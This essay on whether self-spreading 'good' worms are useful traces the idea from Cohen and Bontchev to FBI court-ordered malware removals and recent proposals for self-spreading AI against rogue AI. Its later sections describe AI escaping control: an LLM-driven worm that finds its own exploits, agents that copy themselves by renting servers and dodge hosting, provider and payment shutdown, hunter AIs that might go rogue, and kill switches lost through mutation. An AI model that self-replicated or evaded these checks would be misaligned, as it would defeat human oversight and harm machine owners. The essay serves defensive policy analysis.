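People argued over whether a computer virus could be good well before the big internet worms. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal definition of a virus, thought it could, and offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one. According to *Are There Good Viruses?*, Cohen had not paid out the prize. For *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, which the same source dates to a 1994 conference, Bontchev asked members of an online forum on viruses why they disliked the idea of good viruses. He sorted their answers into twelve objections and then tried to design a program that would meet them all.

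| Objection to a good virus | Bontchev's remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody controls where it spreads | It goes only where a user has sent a signed invitation |
| Antivirus programs cannot tell it from a bad one | It identifies itself with a digital signature |
| It wastes memory, disk space and processor time | One copy per machine, at negligible cost |
| Its author cannot recall copies with bugs | Signed orders tell copies to update or terminate |
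| It breaks programs that check themselves for changes | It leaves other programs alone |
| An ordinary program could do the same job | People use it only where copying itself is an advantage |
| It changes data without authorisation | The invitation gives authorisation |
| It may cost the user copyright or support rights | It is self-contained and alters no one else's software |
| Attackers can turn it into a weapon | The signature exposes any change |
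| It gives virus writers an excuse | Researchers condemn uncontrolled release, and the law punishes it |
| Users lose trust in their machines | They get a full account of its actions and can remove it easily |
| People hate the word "virus" | Its makers call it something else |

The proposal depends mostly on the invitation. Bontchev considered a virus that asks permission before each infection and rejected it, because the question might interrupt a hospital computer at a critical moment with nobody there to answer. He also examined a maintenance virus of Cohen's that looked for an invitation file on each machine. It did better on the twelve tests than the other examples, but it had no way to prove its identity, so anyone could have altered it. Existing viruses that hunted other viruses did worst, failing ten of the twelve.

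Bontchev's best example of success was an antivirus package that checks each computer as it logs in to a company network, offers to copy a newer version of itself to that computer, and refuses access if the user declines. *The Good Virus* (WeLiveSecurity, 2011) notes that antivirus updating now works much as he suggested. A program that copies itself can therefore be safe and useful, though Bontchev admits that most people would not call this one a virus. He had in effect reached one half of Weaver and Ellis's dilemma twelve years before they did. His remedies don't help a counter-worm meant for machines whose owners haven't agreed to receive it.

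Schneier, by contrast, blames the method of spreading itself. He says that good software distribution lets people choose the options they want, suits the installation to the machine, makes it easy to stop or undo, and makes it easy to find out what has been installed where. He argues that improving a program in any of these ways makes it worse at spreading as a worm, and vice versa.

Later counter-worms weaken part of Schneier's argument. Hajime fetched different modules for different processors, Wifatch disappeared when the owner rebooted the device, and Isenberg's controller would have kept a record of every copy. Such features make a worm somewhat larger or slower, but they did not stop Hajime or Wifatch from spreading. Giving owners a choice does limit spread, because a program that waits for permission cannot reach an owner who never answers. Bontchev's update package also shows that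 copying is not itself the problem, so Schneier's argument is stronger if it is about programs that break in.

Schneier's practical warning holds up better. In a longer version of the essay, he points out that some worms written to be harmless did damage because of bugs. He finds it even more revealing that many worms written to do damage turned out harmless. In both cases, the people who wrote the worms could not predict what they would do once released. Administrators who send a patch to hundreds of their own machines sometimes break them all, but they can at least stop the process. A stop order like Isenberg's partly answers this objection, but it works only after somebody has noticed the damage, and only on machines that still have a working connection.

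### Spreading alerts instead of code

Vigilante, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Cambridge University and Microsoft Research, takes a middle course. Machines warn one another automatically about a new worm, but each decides for itself whether the warning is true and makes its own protection. The process has five steps:

1. Some machines act as detectors and run modified copies of programs that worms attack. In one version, the detector marks all data that arrives from the network and raises an alarm if the processor is about to execute any of it.
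2. The detector searches its log for the messages that caused the alarm and puts them in a *self-certifying alert*, along with the name of the vulnerable program and the type of flaw. The alert for Slammer is 457 bytes long.
3. It sends the alert to other machines.
4. Each recipient replays the messages against its own copy of the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can throw away afterwards. It first edits the messages so that a successful attack will trigger a harmless function called "Verified". If that function runs, the flaw is real.
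5. The recipient traces how the attack took control and generates a filter that blocks messages which would follow the same path.

Recipients don't have to trust the sender, because a false alert fails the test in step 4. This deals with the false alarms that worried Weaver and Ellis, since a mistaken detector only makes each recipient run a short test, whereas a mistaken counter-worm would break into it. Alerts also contain no orders, so they avoid the risk of a stolen key that Wifatch had. Costa and colleagues tested a Windows prototype against Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, and reported that it could contain fast worms that used unknown flaws, and do so without blocking innocent traffic.

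Alerts do start late, and *Worm Versus Alert* models this as a game in which each machine has a small chance of being a detector and no alerts go out until the worm hits one. If one machine in 1,000 is a detector, the worm reaches about 1,000 machines before the first alert, the same head start against which the counter-worm above failed.

But a machine sending alerts doesn't have to search for recipients. In Weaver and Ellis's simulation, a worm needs about 14,000 probes to find one vulnerable machine, which takes 72 seconds at 200 probes a second. A machine with a list of subscribers could send 200 alerts in one second, and each recipient could pass the alert on. Weaver bet in a comment on Schneier's blog that he could get a worm's signature to subscribers in under ten seconds through Akamai, which delivers web content from servers around the world. Testing an alert takes about as long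 as the worm takes to infect a machine, so testing wouldn't make alerts too slow. Speed is therefore no reason to use a counter-worm, at least among machines whose owners have signed up for alerts.

The same comments discuss a simulation by Eran Shir and colleagues that supports this. Honeypots made up 0.4% of the machines, analysed the malware and sent out a countermeasure. In a network of 50,000 machines, 5% were infected before the countermeasure stopped the outbreak, compared with 0.001% in a network of 200 million. That is about 2,500 machines in the first network and 2,000 in the second, which was 4,000 times as large. Schneier thought the proposal was for another benevolent worm, but Shir explained that the honeypots would distribute only a description of the malware. Weaver thought the result was obvious once somebody had solved the engineering problems, which included analysing new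 malware automatically.

Vigilante was one attempt to solve these problems, but it had limits. It could miss attacks that depended on the exact timing of events inside a program, or on data that the program converted before using it. Each alert also describes a working attack, and any criminal who subscribes receives it too. Above all, the filter blocks a worm from entering but does not remove one already inside, and it protects only machines that run Vigilante, which an owner who has ignored a free patch for two years is unlikely to install.

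## Court-ordered removal of malware without a worm

Since 2011, police and prosecutors have stopped or deleted malware on many thousands of computers, mostly without asking the owners first. They used *remote removal*, which means sending commands to infected machines from a central point instead of releasing a program that spreads by itself. In the United States, a court approved each operation in advance.

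Remote removal is the closest comparison for a counter-worm. Both change machines without the owner's prior consent, but in remote removal nothing copies itself or uses cleaned machines to find others. Comparing the two therefore helps separate the harm Welchia caused by spreading from the harm it caused by changing machines without permission.

### The law on good intentions

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written for a warrant against the PlugX malware, quotes the relevant part, which makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command to a protected computer and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A "protected computer" is in practice almost any computer on the internet.

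This definition makes no exception for good motives. Welchia restarted machines and Wifatch shut down a service, so both impaired something the owner had, even if their creators could argue that deleting malware repairs a computer. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter still. Under it, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Logging in to a stranger's router with a default password would appear to be an offence, even if the person changed nothing.

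The US Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations, so the FBI can do what a volunteer cannot, provided it has a warrant. Warrants were once hard to use against botnets because a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which took effect on 1 December 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers anywhere in the country if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in five or more districts.

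The amended rule does not seem to cover what may have been the most useful thing Welchia did, patching machines that no worm had reached. It applies to computers that are already damaged, not ones that are merely vulnerable. It also allows officers to "seize or copy" information. Prosecutors describe deleting malware as seizing it, but installing a patch would be harder to describe that way.

### Coreflood, 2011

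Coreflood was Windows malware that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. Rule 41 had not yet changed, so the Justice Department sued 13 unnamed operators in a federal court in Connecticut and obtained a temporary restraining order. On 12 April 2011 it seized five of their servers and the internet names that infected computers used to find them. The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes what happened next:

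1. An infected computer contacted its control server, as it did whenever Coreflood started.
2. The request went to a substitute server run by the FBI.
3. If the computer was in the United States, the FBI's server told Coreflood to stop running.
4. Coreflood stopped but remained installed. It started again when the computer did, and the server repeated the command.

The FBI asked for written consent before deleting Coreflood. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*, FBI agent Neumiller (2011) stated that the bureau had tested the uninstall command on computers it had infected for the purpose, and that the command did not affect users' files. Two dozen organisations gave consent. According to Krebs on Security (2011), the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to their computers, and none of the organisations reported ill effects.

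eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* (2011) reports that daily requests from infected US computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April. Prosecutors attributed part of this drop to the restraining order, pointing out that requests had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States but by just over 75% abroad.

The FBI never sent the stop command to computers abroad. If the foreign figure is a fair guide to what would have happened in the US without the stop command and the notices to owners, those measures only account for the difference between about 25% and 10% of the original level, and most of the decline must have had other causes. One was probably the seizure of the servers, which stopped Coreflood from updating itself to evade antivirus programs. The figures are rough, because they count requests, which depend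 on how often people restart their computers, and because many offices were closed on 22 April, which was Good Friday.

The stop command helped some victims directly. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to stop the loss of data.

The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on to them. Its local offices contacted victims it could identify, including three airports and about 20 hospitals or health care companies, but it could not reach everyone. When it asked to shut down the substitute server in June, it acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on the computers that still had it. The criminals, however, had lost the domain names they needed to control those computers.

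### Emotet, 2021

Emotet spread mainly through e-mails with malicious attachments or links, and then installed other criminals' malware, such as ransomware. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers. Another FBI agent, Newman (2021), explains in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* how the police used those servers.

Infected computers contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes and downloaded any updates. Police outside the United States replaced one of these updates with their own file, which changed Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers. The computers then contacted police servers, which passed nothing on but recorded the computers' addresses so that the authorities could notify the owners. The file was also set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April 2021, though Newman's application covers only disconnecting the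 computers from Emotet's servers.

The police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them apparently in the United States. Only about 2,000 of the US computers, or about 4%, received the file between 26 January and 19 February. Some of the others were perhaps switched off or already clean. Hajime had added far more devices than that in a single day with its MikroTik exploit.

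Newman does not describe any test of the file. The file left in place whatever Emotet had already installed, so a computer could be free of Emotet's operators and still have ransomware on it.

### The Exchange servers, 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its e-mail server software. The hackers had left *web shells*, small scripts that let an outsider send commands to a server. Microsoft released patches, and server owners removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI thought most owners who still had one were unlikely to find it or lacked the skill to remove it.

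A federal court in Houston gave the FBI 14 days from 9 April to delete one hacking group's web shells. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the warrant application. Agents used each web shell's location and password to log in, copied it as evidence and sent a command that deleted only that file. They had first tested the command on an FBI server, where it affected nothing else, and had briefed an outside expert.

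Like the FBI, Cheese entered servers through an intruder's backdoor and closed it, but it deleted files more crudely and then scanned for more servers. The FBI deleted only the files on its list and did nothing further on each server.

The FBI had finished by 13 April. It e-mailed the owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to tell the rest. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* warns that the operation did not patch the flaws or look for other malware. Attackers could therefore have broken into an unpatched server again the same day.

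### PlugX, 2024 to 2025

PlugX lets an intruder copy and delete files on a Windows computer. According to the FBI, hackers paid by the Chinese government used a version that spread through USB drives. Every copy contacted the same internet address for orders. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the French security firm Sekoia bought that address for $7 in September 2023 and found nearly 100,000 other addresses sending requests to it.

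This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French authorities began using it on 18 July 2024 and shared the method with other countries. Ten countries sent 59,475 disinfection payloads to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. That is almost 11 payloads per address. The number of computers may differ from both totals, because several computers can share an address and one computer may have received more than one payload.

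The FBI obtained its first warrant from a court in Pennsylvania on 28 August 2024, and eight more followed. Each time an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its address. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the command to delete PlugX's files and startup entries, stop the program and remove it. The FBI tested the command and found it did not affect legitimate files. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

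Many others probably remained infected. In December the FBI still believed that numerous US computers were infected, and more than 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The command the FBI described also didn't clean USB drives, so an infected drive could start the infection again. CyberInsider reports that Sekoia had devised a way to disinfect drives.

The Exchange warrant listed the computers it covered, while the PlugX warrants described theirs as US computers that had this version of PlugX and contacted this server. A judge can check less in a description than in a list, but this description still kept the operation narrow because uninfected computers had no reason to contact the server, and the FBI did not have to probe any of them.

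### Routers and larger botnets

The same rule can apply to the kind of device that Wifatch and Hajime entered. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* against the KV botnet concerns home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had infected.

The number of infected devices is a harder problem. In 2025 Google won an injunction in the Southern District of New York against the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0. *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025) describes a botnet of over ten million devices, more than 2,000 times as many as the FBI cleaned of PlugX. An injunction can help cut operators off from a botnet, as the seizures did with Coreflood, but the malware stays on each device until somebody removes it.

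### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Coreflood operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", Krebs on Security reported. Supporters pointed out that owners could opt out, but an owner had to know about the infection to do so. In Dark Reading's *Feds Ready To Take Next Step Of Uninstalling Coreflood Malware*, security researcher Gunter Ollmann expected the debate over government overreach to continue, but thought forced removal would do more good.

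In the later operations, owners learned what the FBI had done only afterwards. The FBI argues that early publicity would let hackers change their malware before agents could delete it. This was a good reason in the Exchange case, where the web shells still gave hackers a way in, but a weak one for PlugX. The press had reported the French operation in July 2024, a month before the first US warrant, and the hackers had lost the server in 2023. The FBI was still asking to delay notice in December, so some owners may have waited more than four months to hear that it had sent commands to their computers. The Coreflood botnet shrank even though that operation was public from its first days.

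Computers abroad are a separate problem because a US warrant doesn't bind other countries. With Coreflood, the FBI sent no commands abroad and passed the addresses of infected computers to foreign police. With PlugX, the server received each computer's address before sending the command, though the FBI notes that an address shows a computer's location only "within limits". With Emotet, infected computers all over the world downloaded the police file, but in the application Newman explains the authority only for changing computers in the United States. Newman sought a warrant even for the US computers "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were acting jointly.

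People also worried that a command might break something. SecureWorld asked what would happen if the FBI crashed somebody's server and cited the FBI's test in answer, but a test on one server cannot cover every configuration. The best evidence on this risk comes from Coreflood. If the 19,000 commands went to separate computers and the owners would have noticed and reported any failure, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 6,300. However, Digital Trends reported that the government had cautioned before the uninstalling began that removal might have unexpected effects.

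None of the four operations is known to have caused an outage. This suggests that Welchia's worst effects came from its spreading, since remote removal produces nothing like the ping flood that slowed the Navy's network. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading, because the FBI also made smaller changes than Welchia, installing no patches and restarting no machines. Some of Welchia's other problems, such as badly installed patches, could also have happened in a central operation that attempted the same repairs.

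### Months of preparation

Remote removal is slow to start:

| Operation | Starting point | Action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Exchange | Microsoft's announcement, 2 March 2021 | Removal complete, 13 April 2021 | 6 weeks |
| PlugX, France | Sekoia acquires the address, September 2023 | Removal begins, 18 July 2024 | 10 months |
| PlugX, United States | Sekoia acquires the address, September 2023 | First warrant, 28 August 2024 | 11 months |
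| SocksEscort | French investigation opens, June 2024 | Coordinated action, 11 March 2026 | 21 months |
| Emotet | Planning begins | Takeover of servers, January 2021 | 2 years |

The figure for Emotet comes from Packet Storm's *Emotet*. SocksEscort was a criminal service that relayed its customers' internet traffic. The Paris Prosecutor's Office (2026) says the service was dismantled, so the case shows how long an investigation can take rather than how long it takes to clean devices. A fast worm can reach nearly every vulnerable machine within hours.

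Most of the delay comes from tracing servers, gaining control of them and coordinating with other countries. The courts are probably not the main cause. Agents applied for the Emotet and PlugX warrants by telephone, and the FBI completed the Exchange removal two weeks after the scan that counted the remaining web shells.

Waiting also has some benefits. During the six weeks before the Exchange removal, owners cleaned thousands of servers themselves, so the FBI had to enter only hundreds. Once the authorities take over the malware's control server, they can often prevent further harm before they delete anything, as they did with Coreflood. The Exchange web shells had no such server, and hackers could use them until the day the FBI removed them. None of these operations would have been fast enough to stop a worm that wiped disks within hours.

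Remote removal also requires a way to send the malware commands. All four operations used the malware's own controls, and Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that Coreflood, an old botnet, did not check who was sending its commands, unlike many newer ones. The method would not have worked on Hajime, which checked signatures and had no central server. The case for counter-worms is stronger against malware like this, and would also be stronger against a rogue AI that spread without a central server. But if a counter-worm could get into the infected machines, the police could usually get in the same way from a central system like the one Lemos suggested.

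## Proposals for self-spreading AI against rogue AI

Blaster and Mirai each carried a short, fixed list of exploits or passwords, so owners could stop them by fixing those weaknesses. In June 2026, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge described a worm that instead used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to examine each machine and work out a way in (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*).

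The worm carried its own model, which anyone can download and which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that machine. No AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model, and the police would have had no central server to seize.

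The court-ordered removals all worked through the malware's own controls, and a worm like this one has none. Patching one flaw doesn't stop it either, because it can look for another. The worm did what its makers intended, so it was not a rogue AI, but a rogue AI could spread in the same way. Whether to send AI after a rogue AI has therefore become a practical question.

### What the Toronto worm did

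Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and IoT devices. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper gives the share it exploited as 73.8% of the network. In fact 23.1 is 70% of 33, and 73.8% is the ratio of machines exploited to vulnerabilities found.)

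Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most failures came from malformed commands, and few from choosing the wrong strategy. Different copies of the worm made up for this by repeatedly trying machines that had resisted earlier copies. The worm also read published advisories during the run and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training had ended.

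The test network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The experiment shows that the worm can attack weak machines of many kinds, but not that it could find the few weak machines in a well-maintained network or survive there once somebody was looking for it. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they expect better models to make fewer mistakes.

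The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, or a little over three machines a day, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The case for an authorised counter-worm rested largely on the speed of worms like Slammer. With the Toronto worm, administrators would have had days to find the infection and patch or disconnect machines. Guan and colleagues expect this window to shrink as hardware and models improve.

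The same technique could help a counter-worm with the first problem Weaver and Ellis list, intruders who close the hole they came in through. A counter-worm that devises its own attacks could look for another hole. It might also choose the right patch for each machine, whereas Welchia had patches for only a few languages.

Neither advantage has experimental support yet. The Toronto worm attacked machines with planted weaknesses, and the experiment did not test whether it could enter a machine that a competent intruder had already locked. Malformed commands also matter more in a repair than in an attack. If an exploit fails, the worm can try again, but a badly written change to a router's settings may cut the router off.

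Guan and colleagues do not recommend a counter-worm. They propose defences that an organisation applies to its own network:

- monitoring for the worm's habits, such as reusing stolen passwords on one machine after another;
- using AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and automating the checks that delay patches;
- requiring every request between machines to prove its identity and permission;
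- dividing the network so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others;
- removing software that a machine doesn't need.

They also suggest adapting the worm itself to identify and patch vulnerabilities. Organisations would use it to test their own infrastructure, without entering anyone else's machines. All of these measures depend on owners acting. The owners of the home routers that Wifatch entered had not acted, and a worm that adapts to each device could use such routers too.

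### RAND's three options

The fullest discussion of using self-spreading AI against rogue AI is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by RAND, a US policy research organisation. Vermeer considers only an extreme emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and the authorities have concluded that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. He looked for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and examined three.

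One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and data centres might be particularly well shielded. The pulse might also damage the less protected electricity grid, which people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

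Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

1. Stop the largest network operators from exchanging the information that directs traffic between networks. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes through smaller networks.
2. Switch off the root servers, which stand at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this is easier. But the AI could use numerical addresses and never look up a name.
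3. Physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without using the internet to coordinate.

The remaining option is to send other AI programs after it. Vermeer describes two designs:

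| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use up the computing power the rogue AI needs | Find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it |
| Entry | Advanced hacking ability, to get into new machines and stay there | The same |
| Ability to compete | Changes itself quickly enough to settle in new environments and hold its own against the AI | Can disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent with a lot of computing power |
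| Control | Ideally, a built-in kill switch | Stays under human control, or reliably pursues the aims people intend |

Vermeer thinks these tools look more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown and would do less damage to the infrastructure people depend on, but he also calls them highly speculative. He compares them only with these two very poor alternatives, because he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting the power to data centres. His comparison therefore doesn't show that self-spreading AI would do better than those local measures, or than the defences Guan and colleagues recommend.

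### Digital vermin

The idea of digital vermin came from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, who imagined digital organisms that escaped from a simulation and "went feral" on real computers. Vermeer adapts the idea into a weapon against a rogue AI, and compares it to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. The vermin would spread from machine to machine and run useless calculations, much as a fork bomb (a program that keeps starting copies of itself) overwhelms a single computer.

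Suppose a processor divides its time equally among the programs running on it. If nine vermin programs run beside one program belonging to the rogue AI, the AI gets a tenth of the processor. The vermin would also slow every other program on the machine, including the one the owner bought it to run. Digital vermin would work by slowing machines down, whereas Welchia slowed the US Navy's network by accident.

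Vermin would neither remove the rogue AI nor patch the vulnerability it used, so they are not quite a counter-worm. They would still enter machines without the owners' consent, in every country the AI had reached. Weaver and Ellis's warning about acts of war would apply more strongly, because the damage would be deliberate.

Vermeer doubts that vermin could survive against a sufficiently capable AI, which might adapt faster than they do and wipe them out. The AI might also have secured its machines against them in advance. A program with full control of a machine can normally stop other programs on it, so the vermin would have to gain equal control or hide.

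The kill switch is a harder problem. People would want one to recover their computers after the emergency, but Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI could discover the switch and use it against the vermin. It would help to sign the stop order, as Wifatch's developers signed their commands. The AI would then have to steal the key or find a mistake in the code that checks the signature.

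A signature would not stop the vermin from changing themselves. Over many generations, the switch might stop working in some copies, and a stop order would leave those copies running. Suppose a million copies are running and the switch has failed in one in 10,000. The order leaves 100, and after just over 13 doublings there are a million again, none of which responds to the switch. The designers could forbid changes to that part of the code, but they would have to enforce the rule on machines they did not control.

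Vermeer introduces both designs as "tool AI", meaning narrow programs whose ability to act independently has been removed or restricted, but he then requires the vermin to evolve faster than their opponent can respond. A program that can do this may no longer qualify as tool AI.

### Hunter/killer AI

Hunter/killer AI is a counter-worm in the full sense, because it would spread to infected machines and remove what it found there. Vermeer mainly doubts whether it could be both effective and controllable. The rogue AI would act without waiting for permission, so a hunter that had to wait might lose. But a hunter with the same freedom might itself go rogue. He suggests that a separate AI could supervise the hunter, though this might restrict it too much to win. How serious this conflict is depends on how reliably AI agents keep to their assigned tasks.

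The best argument for the hunter is that it could have more computing power. The rogue AI would have to steal its resources from scattered machines and defend them, while governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that an AI's abilities depend on how much computing power it has.

The Toronto worm's copies on small devices relied on a model running elsewhere. A hunter could work the same way, with small programs on the infected machines and all the reasoning done in a data centre that the defenders own. If the defenders switched off the data centre, the small programs could do little, so such a hunter might be easier to stop than Wifatch or Hajime.

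The drawback is that every copy would need a working connection to the data centre, which a rogue AI could block on any machine it controlled. It is also less clear why a centrally run hunter needs to spread by itself. Like the central system Lemos proposed, it could attack most infected machines directly, though not those behind firewalls.

Vermeer recommends treating his options as layers: AI tools might go first, then an internet shutdown to limit the rogue AI's spread, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would cut the hunter AI off from its data centre and its operators. Any copies that could continue alone would do so when nobody could correct them, and if none could, the shutdown would end the hunt.

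He concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective answer to a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so he emphasizes prevention. He also concludes that governments should plan together beforehand, so that quick local and national responses could replace a single drastic American one. A prior agreement could settle which country may enter whose machines, but it would not obtain the owners' consent.

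RAND has also studied how a government might decide on a response to rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, summarises four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the senior US officials who would have to recommend a response to the president. The exercise did not involve building a hunter AI.

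### An immune system for the internet

Other proposals start from biology. The body finds and destroys most infections without anyone directing it, while the owner of an infected router has to notice the problem and fix it. Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, ask what it would take for the internet to have an immune system. Jon Crowcroft, a co-author, had also worked on Vigilante.

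They call their proposed defender an *antibotty*, a combination of "antibody" and "botnet". Their example is a phone that joins the wifi at a friend's house, where nobody has updated the other devices for some time. It would work like this:

1. Each device checks the others nearby for signs of malware.
2. If it finds a problem, it either cuts the affected device off from the network or breaks into it and installs a patch before a botnet can get in.
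3. Neighbouring devices can pass on the isolated device's traffic and filter out anything harmful until somebody has patched it.
4. If no patch exists, as with an old camera whose manufacturer has lost interest, the neighbours can refuse to connect to it at all.

An antibotty would therefore enter machines without the owner's consent. Madhavapeddy and colleagues call it a vigilante, and argue that it acts in the interests of the local community and announces what it is doing. They don't say that it would copy itself to the devices it repairs. If it only repairs a device and leaves, a mistake on that device would not spread to others as a worm's does.

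Proponents expect antibotties to outpace botnets because each antibotty checks only a few neighbouring devices, while a botnet searches the whole internet. This is an advantage against an attacker outside the house, but it disappears once malware infects a device inside and can search the same few neighbours, as Welchia did in offices.

Local searching also works better in a house than in a company. If each of 20 devices checks the other 19, a full round takes 380 checks, which no one would notice. With 5,000 machines, a round takes about 25 million checks. Antibotties in a large organisation would have to divide the work among themselves, which Welchia's copies could not do.

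According to Madhavapeddy and colleagues, the greatest danger is that an antibotty cannot easily distinguish a pacemaker from a light bulb. In the body, the blood-brain barrier keeps most antibodies out of the brain. As an equivalent, they suggest a hierarchy of controllers that would coordinate groups of antibotties, along with several layers of protection of limited scope. But someone would still have to tell the controllers which devices are critical, and owners who never update their devices are unlikely to have done so.

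An adversary could join the antibotties' network and learn new attacks from their alerts, a weakness Vigilante's alerts also have. One solution is to encrypt alerts so that only trusted devices can read them. Another is to make devices run more varied software, so that a single attack works on fewer of them. Varying the software doesn't require breaking into devices, and it would help against later worms like Blaster as well as against AI. It would probably help less against a worm that works out a new attack for each machine.

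Madhavapeddy and colleagues presented antibotties as a thought experiment and warned that antibotties could themselves become a threat. By April 2026, Madhavapeddy thought the internet might need them far sooner than he had expected, because Anthropic's Mythos model could chain vulnerabilities on different devices without human help.

### Defensive replicators

A discussion on the forum LessWrong applied the immune-system idea to AI programs that spread without breaking into computers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, is about agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on a computer for long periods. A few text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguish one agent from another. To copy itself, an agent can rent a server, install OpenClaw, upload its files and start the new copy. It can pay to use a commercial model over the internet, so it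 doesn't need to steal one.

The post compares the likely harm (scams, spam and wasted computing power) to that of computer viruses, and puts the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. The main ways to stop such agents are hosting companies closing their servers, AI companies refusing their requests, and financial services cutting off their money. All of these are harder if an agent uses an openly available model and a hosting network that nobody controls.

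One reader commented optimistically that, since anyone can start a self-replicating agent, it should not be hard to add an "immune system" of defensive ones if needed.

The post's author doubted that the analogy holds. The body recognises immune cells and works with them, but treats pathogens as intruders. A defensive agent would not have that recognition or cooperation by default. A hosting company that found a self-copying agent on its servers would have good reason to shut it down without first finding out its purpose.

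The author also objected that defenders would spend some of their effort on useful work, while their rivals spent all of theirs on survival and copying. If a hostile program doubles ten times while a defensive one doubles only eight times, the ratio of defenders to rivals falls to a quarter of what it was. Defenders could also mutate in harmful directions, as happens in the body with leukaemia, a cancer of the blood and immune system.

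The author also suggested how to give defenders a privileged position:

1. A recognised organisation signs each defensive agent with a secret key, together with a unique identifier and the time.
2. The agent shows this signature to hosting companies, AI companies and security firms, which agree to leave it alone.
3. The signature expires after a fixed period, and the agent shuts itself down.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a copied signature but not from a stolen signing key, since the thief could issue new signatures. Another choice is whether the signature should cover the agent's files. If it does, any change to them makes it invalid, which would catch a defender that had drifted from its purpose. But it would also disqualify a defender that had usefully rewritten its own instructions, and such adaptation is one of the main reasons for using an AI agent.

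Another reply suggested that the defenders' advantage would instead come from people giving them money and computing power and trying to deny both to hostile agents. Vermeer sees the same advantage for hunter/killer AI, and it is a reasonable answer to the objection about competition. It also makes self-copying less necessary, because an organisation that pays for the servers can start as many defenders as it wants and keep a list of them. The post's author thought that letting defenders reproduce seemed, at first glance, a bad idea.

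Nobody in the exchange settled whether defensive agents would enter other people's machines. They could run on rented servers with the hosting company's approval, without breaking in. To delete a hostile agent from a server somebody else had rented, they would need either the hosting company's help or an exploit. Another reader pointed out that the immune system recognises pathogens by their surface, without reading their DNA. The reader added that hosting and AI companies are the ones who can see the equivalent signs, such as a program that constantly rents new servers. A hosting company that recognises a hostile agent can close its account, so in this case a defensive agent may have little to do except report what it sees.

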